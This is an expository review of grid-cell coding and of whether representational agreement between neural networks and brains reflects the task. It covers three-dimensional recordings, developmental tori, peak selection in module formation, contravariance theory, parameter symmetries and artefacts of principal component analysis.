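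Whether bent lattices count against a task-based explanation depends on the task. Pure path integration has the same symmetry everywhere, but navigating a real room also involves using walls and landmarks, which break that symmetry. In *Are grid cells used for navigation?*, Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues (2023) argue that the distortions are inconsistent with grid cells providing a global measure of distance, and that these deviations from symmetry are key to understanding what the cells do.

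### Irregular fields in three dimensions

Movements also combine in the same way in three dimensions, where most theories of optimal coding predict a regular lattice. The usual candidates are hexagonal close packing and face-centred cubic packing, the two densest ways of stacking equal spheres. Both consist of flat hexagonal layers 0.816 lattice spacings apart.

Grieves, Jedidi-Ayoub and colleagues tested this in *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* (2021), with seven rats in a climbing frame of about one cubic metre. The rats explored a flat arena before and after the frame, and 47 cells had stable grids in both arena sessions. In the frame, these cells still fired at stable places, but the fields were larger, more variable in size and further apart. Each cell had about three fields, as in the arena, even though the frame had much more space.

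The fields were not arranged in a lattice. The distances between them varied as much as in shuffled data. When the researchers shifted a cell's map upwards, it did not match itself as the layers of a dense packing would, although the same analysis found such matches in simulated lattices. They also cut the maps along every possible plane and found no more hexagonal structure than chance would produce. When they projected the cells' activity onto the floor, about 13% of the cells did have a hexagonal pattern. The cells' grouping into modules also did not carry over from the arena to the frame, since a cell's spacing in the arena did not predict its spacing in the frame.

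In *Locally ordered representation of 3D space in the entorhinal cortex*, Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues (2021) recorded bats in free flight and found more order than in rats. According to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, the distances between neighbouring fields were similar in bats but the angles were not, while in rats neither was regular. Grieves and colleagues think movement explains the difference better than species does. A bat can fly in any direction, whereas the rats mostly followed the bars of the frame and preferred horizontal routes.

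These results fit poorly with the idea that the symmetry of movement alone produces regular lattices. But it is unclear whether the rats tracked their position in all three dimensions, and their ancestors mostly moved on surfaces. Bats are the stronger case because flying animals need to navigate in a volume. Neither result excludes every explanation based on the task or on efficient coding. *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells* presents a coding theory that predicts fields stretched in a different direction in each module, rather than a regular three-dimensional lattice. However, most of the stretched fields in earlier recordings were close to vertical. More recently, *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Balasubramanian, 2026) reported locally ordered three-dimensional fields in a network trained only to predict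 its next sensory input.

It is also unknown whether the population activity stays on a torus when rats move in three dimensions. The climbing-frame recordings covered 115 grid cells in total from seven rats, far fewer per animal than the torus analysis requires.

### Before the first exploration

Recordings from rat pups can isolate the effect of an animal's own experience. In *A Developmental Switch in Place Cell Accuracy*, cells with stable grids were very rare 20 to 21 days after birth and reached adult proportions at 22 to 23 days. Rats begin to explore a few days earlier, so these dates alone are compatible with pups learning the grid by walking around.

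Later studies make that unlikely. In *Grid cells in rats deprived of geometric experience during development* (2023), Ulsaker-Janke, Waaga and colleagues raised rats for their first few months inside opaque spheres, without corners or straight walls. The adult rats still had grid cells, although the cells sometimes needed a few days in an ordinary environment before they fired in a stable periodic pattern. However, the rats could walk inside the spheres, so they had plenty of practice at combining movements.

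*Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from much younger pups. The researchers found tori by day 10, before the pups' eyes and ears opened and before they could walk on four legs. Rings of the kind that encode heading were present by day 9. According to an abstract from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, these pups were asleep, and the researchers could record up to about 1,000 cells at once.

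| Age in days | What the recordings show |
|---|---|
| 8 | Traces of directional tuning in single cells |
| 9 | Rings |
| 10 | Several separate tori, already coordinated with the rings |
| About 14 | The theta rhythm begins to modulate the tori, after the eyes open |
| 15 to 16 | Pups start to explore, and the maps begin to align with landmarks |
| About 21 | Stable, periodic firing fields |

*Dynamics of ring and torus manifolds in development* (Guardamagna, 2026) gives the date for theta, a rhythm of several cycles per second. Earlier recordings of head-direction cells fit the same sequence. Before the eyes opened, the cells' preferred directions drifted together, as if the ring were intact but had no fixed link to the outside world.

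The tori appeared as the cells' activity became less synchronised across the whole network and inhibitory connections increased. The maturing circuit therefore seems to produce the shared periods, and experience then connects them to places. This rules out the statistics of exploration as the original source of the torus, but not every kind of input, because a pup that cannot walk still twitches and crawls, and spontaneous activity could help to tune connections. The recordings also cannot show whether the cells of a ten-day-old pup would have hexagonal maps, since measuring a map requires an animal that moves through space.

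### Modules from a smooth gradient

The several tori on day 10 raise the question of how a growing brain divides its grid cells into modules. Many properties of entorhinal cells change gradually from the top of the region to the bottom, but the lattice spacing changes in jumps. Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025) showed in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* how a gradual change can produce jumps.

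Khona and colleagues began with a single module. In an attractor network, neurons inhibit others nearby, and a pattern of evenly spaced bumps of activity forms by itself. The inhibition does not need a special shape, as long as the connections are equally strong in all directions, mostly inhibitory and strong overall, and the neurons' response is not symmetric around zero. They drew many connection profiles at random from those that meet these conditions, and all produced grid-like patterns.

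The spacing of the pattern depends on the frequency at which the Fourier transform of the connection profile peaks, because the wave with that frequency grows fastest. If the connections widen gradually along the cortex, this frequency and the spacing also change gradually, and no modules form.

Khona and colleagues then added a second set of connections, slightly wider and with the same width d everywhere. Its Fourier transform has many narrow peaks at fixed frequencies. The graded connections contribute one broad peak, which slides along this row as one moves through the cortex. The highest point of the sum stays on one narrow peak until the broad one has moved far enough, and then jumps to the next. They call this peak selection. The possible periods are

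d / (m + φ/2π), for whole numbers m,

where φ depends on the shape of the fixed connections. In simulations, each module responded to movement independently of its neighbours, even though the connections crossed the borders without a break. The number of modules stayed the same when the sheet of neurons grew. MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* points out a testable consequence, that no gene or cell property needs to jump at a module's border.

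For one rat with four measured modules, the best fit has φ = 0. If d corresponds to 195 cm on the floor, the periods are:

| m | Predicted period | Measured period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.5 cm | 98.4 cm |
| 3 | 65.0 cm | 65.0 cm |
| 4 | 48.8 cm | 48.4 cm |
| 5 | 39.0 cm | 38.8 cm |

The fit is impressive, but it covers only four numbers from one animal, and the scale, φ and the first value of m were chosen to match. Khona and colleagues report good fits for other animals with several known periods. They predict an average ratio of 1.37 between neighbouring periods, taken over four modules and all values of φ, while the average in recordings is about 1.42.

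### Evolution is also a learner

The task can shape even a code that exists before experience, because evolution is also a learning process, in which genes change instead of weights and the training data are the lives of an animal's ancestors. If ancestors with a toroidal code found their way home more reliably, the task shaped the code even though no pup has to learn it. The recordings from day 10 therefore separate the effects of the individual's experience from those of its inheritance, but they cannot determine how much of the inherited code is due to the ancestors' task and how much to the ways in which a cortex can grow.

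Evolution has inductive biases too, because it can select only among the circuits that development produces. Khona and colleagues note that modular solutions are a vanishingly small share of all possible solutions, so it is unclear how evolution finds them. Peak selection is a possible answer, because a gradient and two sets of connections are enough to produce modules, and extending the gradient's range adds another module without new genetic instructions. Hexagonal patterns are also easy to grow, because many connection profiles produce them. A brain might therefore have hexagonal grids because they are efficient, easy to build, or both.

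Comparing species is of limited help. Bats crawling on a surface have the same hexagonal maps as rats and mice, but all three may have inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. Flies are much more distantly related, but their heading ring provides little evidence about evolution's biases, because any continuous code for heading with a distinct pattern for each direction forms a loop. The bats' irregular fields in flight are also ambiguous, because natural selection may not favour a lattice in a volume, or development may be unable to turn a circuit for surfaces into one that produces such a lattice.

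The most informative cases are those in which the efficient code differs from the one that grows easily. The modules' periods may be one such case. In the optimal codes of Dorrell and colleagues, modules avoid simple ratios, which make distant places look alike. Peak selection with φ = 0 produces the simple ratios 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4. In the rat above, if the four modules' lattices have the same orientation, a move of 195 cm along a lattice direction returns every module to within 3% of a cycle of its starting phase, which makes the code poor for anything larger than a small room. Rotating the modules relative to one another would help, since a turn of 5 degrees displaces a point 195 cm away by 17 cm. Dorrell and colleagues predict rotations of about this size, so measuring periods and orientations in the same animals would show whether the rotations make up for the ratios.

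## What agreement between networks can and cannot show

Some trained networks develop hexagonal units that resemble grid cells, and networks with different architectures develop waves when they learn modular addition. When two learners with different wiring and training develop the same structure on the same task, researchers often conclude that the task must have caused it.

Agreement between learners is evidence of the task's influence only if they would probably have disagreed without it. They might also agree because they share a bias, or because the same method of analysis put the structure into both results. If a task has many solutions, the task alone gives no reason to expect agreement. Two papers from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about how much a task restricts its solutions.

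### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can solve it, and the more alike any two solutions should be. They did not formally define "harder" or "alike". *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) defines both terms and proves theorems about networks with ReLU units or a smoothed version of ReLU.

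Two layers are weakly aligned if one linear map, plus a constant, converts the first network's activity into the second's for every input. They are strongly aligned if each neuron in one network matches a single neuron in the other, apart from a scale factor. Both definitions use the activity before the activation function is applied.

By the first theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned in two successive layers, they must be strongly aligned in the earlier one, for the neurons the task uses. For example, suppose two neurons in network A receive z₁ and z₂, and two neurons in network B receive z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. A linear map relates these inputs. But after ReLU, A's activity bends along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, while B's bends along the two diagonals. A one-to-one linear map can't move or remove a bend, so if the next layers of both networks read out these bends, those layers cannot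 be weakly aligned.

The difficulty of a task for a given layer is m, the smallest number of used neurons in that layer with which a network of that architecture can solve the task. A neuron counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of the bend in its activation function and the next layer uses its output. If the layer has d neurons, at least a fraction m/d of them must match. For example, if a task needs 100 used neurons in a layer of 500, only 20% of the layer's neurons are guaranteed to match.

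The second theorem also requires the networks to be minimal, meaning that no neuron in a layer is redundant. No neuron may duplicate or mirror another, no group of neurons may collapse into a linear function, and each neuron must bend somewhere that no other neuron does. If two minimal networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, their neurons match in the layer before, then in the one before that, and so on. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. It can fail only for exceptional choices of weights, and the probability that random weights are among them is zero.

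Some experiments fit this view. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Imran Thobani and colleagues on image classifiers trained from different random weights. The relationship between the networks' activity was nearly linear before each activation function, much less linear after it, and nearly linear again at the next layer. Ann Huang and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics, although their weights differed more.

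Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks. They leave open whether real networks and brains are minimal, and whether training steers weights towards the exceptional set.

### The same function with a different geometry

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show how much a hidden layer's geometry can vary when networks are not minimal. They describe this geometry by the dot products between the layer's activity patterns for every pair of inputs, and compare two networks by correlating these dot products.

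Their example is XOR, the task of telling whether two inputs, each −1 or 1, are different. They trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU neurons, and 296 reached almost zero error. These fell into six types and two families, with 140 networks in one family and 156 in the other. The networks in one family respond to the difference between the inputs, and those in the other respond to their sum. After rescaling, one type from each family has these hidden activities:

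| Input | Correct answer | Difference network | Sum network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | Same | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| (1, −1) | Different | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (−1, 1) | Different | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | Same | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |

With suitable output weights, both networks give a score of 1 for "different" and −1 for "same", yet the correlation between their geometries is −0.03.

These two networks compute different functions, because their outputs differ on inputs other than the four in the table. But geometry can also change while the function stays the same. Suppose we add a third neuron to the difference network that copies the sum network's first neuron at three times the strength. We give it an output weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output for any input. The difference network's geometry now has a correlation of 0.99 with the sum network's and only 0.08 with its own earlier geometry.

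Theiss and colleagues prove that the function-preserving changes they study affect hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. In ReLU networks, the range of possible correlations with a fixed reference grows with the number of neurons until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function. If the reference is another ReLU network's geometry on the same inputs, a wide enough network can match it arbitrarily closely while computing a different function. With 100 test inputs that have enough independent dimensions, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to reach the full range, from almost perfect agreement to almost perfect opposition, for any reference.

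A preference for small weights usually removes this freedom. The idle neuron in the example adds to the sum of squared weights without affecting the output, so minimising that sum eliminates it. Minimisation also limits rescaling. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, but the sum of squares is smallest only when the incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. Splitting a neuron into duplicates doesn't change the geometry if each copy is balanced in this way. Under a mild condition, which all six XOR types meet, every network that computes a given function with the smallest weights has the same geometry, however many neurons it has.

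### Why the results are compatible

In both papers, uniqueness depends on limiting redundancy. Yamins and Nayebi exclude redundant neurons by definition, while Theiss and colleagues show what redundant neurons can do and how small weights remove their effect. Yamins and Nayebi, whose theory incorporates an earlier version of the Theiss results, split a network's geometry into a core, which is generically the same for all minimal networks with the same function, and a remainder that redundant features can change arbitrarily. Even the core's geometry depends on how many copies of each feature the network has and how strong they are, so Yamins and Nayebi propose giving each distinct feature equal weight before comparing networks.

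Researchers still disagree about how often economy holds in practice. Theiss and colleagues argue that models tend to grow along with the tasks they perform, so harder tasks need not leave fewer implementations. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a model can have many spare parameters and still use most of the neurons in each layer. As indirect evidence, they point out that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests the extra capacity is useful. They suggest measuring m/d by pruning networks or retraining them with narrower layers.

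Economy also makes a solution unique only for a given function, and a task usually specifies answers for only some inputs. Two of the six XOR types tie for the smallest weights. One gives the same hidden pattern to both "same" inputs, while the other does so for both "different" inputs. A preference for small weights can't decide between them, and training found both often, in 83 and 88 of the 296 successful runs. Nor does economy favor any one of the equivalent frequencies in addition modulo a prime.

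The XOR networks agree at the last layer on all four inputs without having matching neurons, even though neither has a spare neuron. This doesn't contradict the zippering theorem, because a neuron's bend counts only if there are inputs arbitrarily close to it on both sides, which is impossible with four isolated points. Yamins and Nayebi themselves mention that unexpected solutions may occur because the set of inputs is too small to reveal the bends.

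### Which economy leads to harmonics

The same gap affects modular addition, because its p² pairs of one-hot vectors are isolated points. No neuron counts as used, so m is zero and the theorems guarantee nothing. The condition at the last layer may also fail. For example, a network that uses only frequency 1 and one that uses only frequency 2 give the same answers modulo 5, but no linear map converts one network's scores into the other's. Contravariance in this form therefore does not explain why researchers find waves in several networks trained on modular addition.

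Nor does a shortage of neurons necessarily lead to waves. Three ReLU neurons can add modulo 5 without them. Let s be the ordinary sum a + b, which lies between 0 and 8, and let the neurons compute s, ReLU(s − 4) and ReLU(s − 5). The remainder is

r = s − 5·(ReLU(s − 4) − ReLU(s − 5)),

and the network gives answer c a score of 2cr − c², which is highest when c = r. For 3 + 4, the neurons output 7, 3 and 2, so r is 2, and the answers 0 to 4 score 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. The same design works for any modulus p, with p − 1 and p in place of 4 and 5. It places the numbers on a line instead of a circle and subtracts p when the sum is too large, as a person would.

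This network uses few neurons but needs large weights. After each neuron is rescaled to minimise its squared weights, the hidden-layer total is about 2,135. The 25-neuron lookup table has the same minimum margin between the correct answer and a wrong one, with a total of about 87. Minimising the number of neurons would therefore favour the three-neuron network over the table, while minimising weights would favour the table. Waves have the advantage under the weight penalties that Morwani and colleagues studied, so calling a network economical does not predict its code unless one specifies what it minimises.

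A brain might need to limit its use of cells, spikes and wiring, and these constraints can also favour different codes. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. If so, agreement between a brain and a network trained with weight decay could come from similar pressures on both learners as well as from the task they share.

The theorems are closer to applying to navigation, because position varies continuously. But Yamins and Nayebi prove them mainly for feedforward networks and only expect them to extend to recurrent ones. Also, networks trained to output coordinates need not agree at the last layer with networks trained to output place-cell activity. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep, changing only the random seed could change how grid-like the units were. If the theorems extend to the networks in that sweep, those networks must have failed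 to meet at least one of the theorems' conditions.

Before rectification, a population of shifted hexagonal cells and a population of striped band cells can carry the same three plane waves. Each cell in one population is then a linear combination of cells in the other, so a linear regression between the populations can fit perfectly. A high regression score between a network and recordings from the entorhinal cortex is therefore compatible with either pattern. The first theorem would rule out such a mismatch only if the next layers were also weakly aligned and the task used the cells in question.

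Idle neurons also complicate searches for harmonics. If we added wave-shaped neurons with zero output weights to a lookup table, its hidden layer would have strong Fourier peaks, but it would still compute the sum by lookup. Deleting a frequency, as Nanda and colleagues did with their transformer's output, is a better test because it shows whether the network's answers depend on that frequency.

### Shared biases

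Researchers often compare different architectures to make a shared bias less likely. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows why this may not be enough. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues used meta-learning, which trains a network's starting weights on many related tasks so it can learn a new one quickly. They compared ordinary feedforward networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers across 430 models.

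One task was to learn a rule about coloured shapes from five labelled images. Starting from random weights, the four architectures reached 64–72% accuracy after 200 training steps. Starting from meta-learned weights, they reached 82–86% after a single step. The meta-learned weights had given very different architectures a similar bias.

The differences did not always disappear. In another task, the networks had to infer x mod m from noisy examples, with starting weights trained on odd moduli and tested on even ones. With 20 examples given as images, the mean squared error ranged from 0.87 for LSTMs to 2.48 for transformers. Bencomo and colleagues measured performance, not the networks' internal codes, but their results show that the number of architectures in a comparison is a poor guide to the number of independent biases.

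Agreement across architectures in modular addition is weaker evidence about the task because most of the networks also shared weight decay and gradient training. Five such networks may provide little more evidence about the task than one. The appropriate control is to remove whatever shared feature could explain the agreement. The kernel machine of Mallinar and colleagues removes most of the likely ones, but not the bias toward a small norm.

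Another control keeps the learners the same and changes the task. If they all still produce waves when the table of answers has no group structure, the task's symmetry cannot be the cause. If the harmonics change to match a new group, as they did when the kernel machine switched from addition to multiplication, the task determines which group's harmonics appear. The learners may still share a general bias toward harmonics over lookup tables. Only a comparison with a different kind of learner could reveal that bias.

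### Waves that the analysis creates

Agreement can also come from the methods researchers use to analyze networks. Principal component analysis produces sinusoids whenever the covariance between two points depends only on the distance between them, as with place-cell targets. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) gives a short proof, and Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the corresponding result for physical systems on lattices of any dimension.

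Random responses can produce these waves if responses to nearby positions are correlated. Suppose many neurons respond randomly to five positions on a ring, with a correlation of 0.5 between responses to neighbouring positions and 0.1 between responses to positions two steps apart. After subtracting each neuron's mean, the cosine and sine of frequency 1 account for 82% of the expected variance, even though no neuron was designed to favour waves. Plotting the cosine against the sine puts the five positions on a circle in the right order.

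Image researchers have long known this effect. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) shows wave-like principal components from patches of a single photograph of a tiger, and notes that these waves have nothing to do with the structure of natural images. (For patches of finite size, the waves are only approximate.)

Small shifts in time have a similar effect, as *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains with a toy example. Every neuron produces the same single bump of activity, but at a slightly different moment. To a first approximation, neuron i's response is

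aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

where z is the bump, z′ its rate of change, aᵢ the neuron's strength and τᵢ its shift. The first component resembles the bump, and the second rises and falls like its rate of change. Larger shifts add a third component with more turning points. The series looks like waves of increasing frequency, although nothing in the data oscillates.

In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Maxwell Shinn's study of these "phantom oscillations". They warn that very different data can have the same principal components, so it is hard to infer where a component came from.

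According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency in each principal component, and slower waves explain more variance. Networks trained on modular addition often look different. McCracken and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each component of one network's embeddings and found frequencies 35, 8 and 25, in order of strength. Smoothness along the number line would have put frequency 1 first. The same check showed that some plots of these embeddings are not circles because they combine two components with different frequencies, so principal component analysis can hide harmonics as well as create them.

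The signature is less helpful for months or positions in a room, where slow waves are expected anyway. In these cases the same mathematics may describe the learner itself, as it does for word2vec and for the networks of Sorscher and colleagues. In *Extracting grid characteristics from spatially distributed place cell inputs using non-negative PCA* (2015), a simple network with one output neuron learned square-like periodic weights from place-cell inputs, and direct principal component analysis of the same inputs gave the same kind of pattern. The waves in the network's weights are real, but they come from the translation symmetry of the inputs. To tell learned waves from an artefact of the analysis, researchers have to look for waves in the weights or in single neurons before applying the analysis.

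Another safeguard is to compare the result with noise that is as smooth as the data, like the filtered noise researchers use to check grid scores. Shuffling the positions is too weak a control because it destroys smoothness along with periodicity, so any smooth code will stand out. If the noise has exactly the same covariance as the data, its principal components will be identical too, and the comparison has to use another measure, such as the shape of single-neuron tuning.

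*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses a matched control to study units that respond to curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. To test whether waves that repeat two or three times per turn were real, the researchers analysed artificial responses that contained only the basic orientation signal, with and without noise. These waves stayed at the noise floor in both cases but were about a hundred times stronger in the real responses.

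The torus in grid-cell recordings is harder to dismiss as an artefact of this kind, even though Gardner and colleagues began with principal component analysis. Smoothness makes activity similar at neighbouring places, but it does not explain why places a full period apart share the same pattern.
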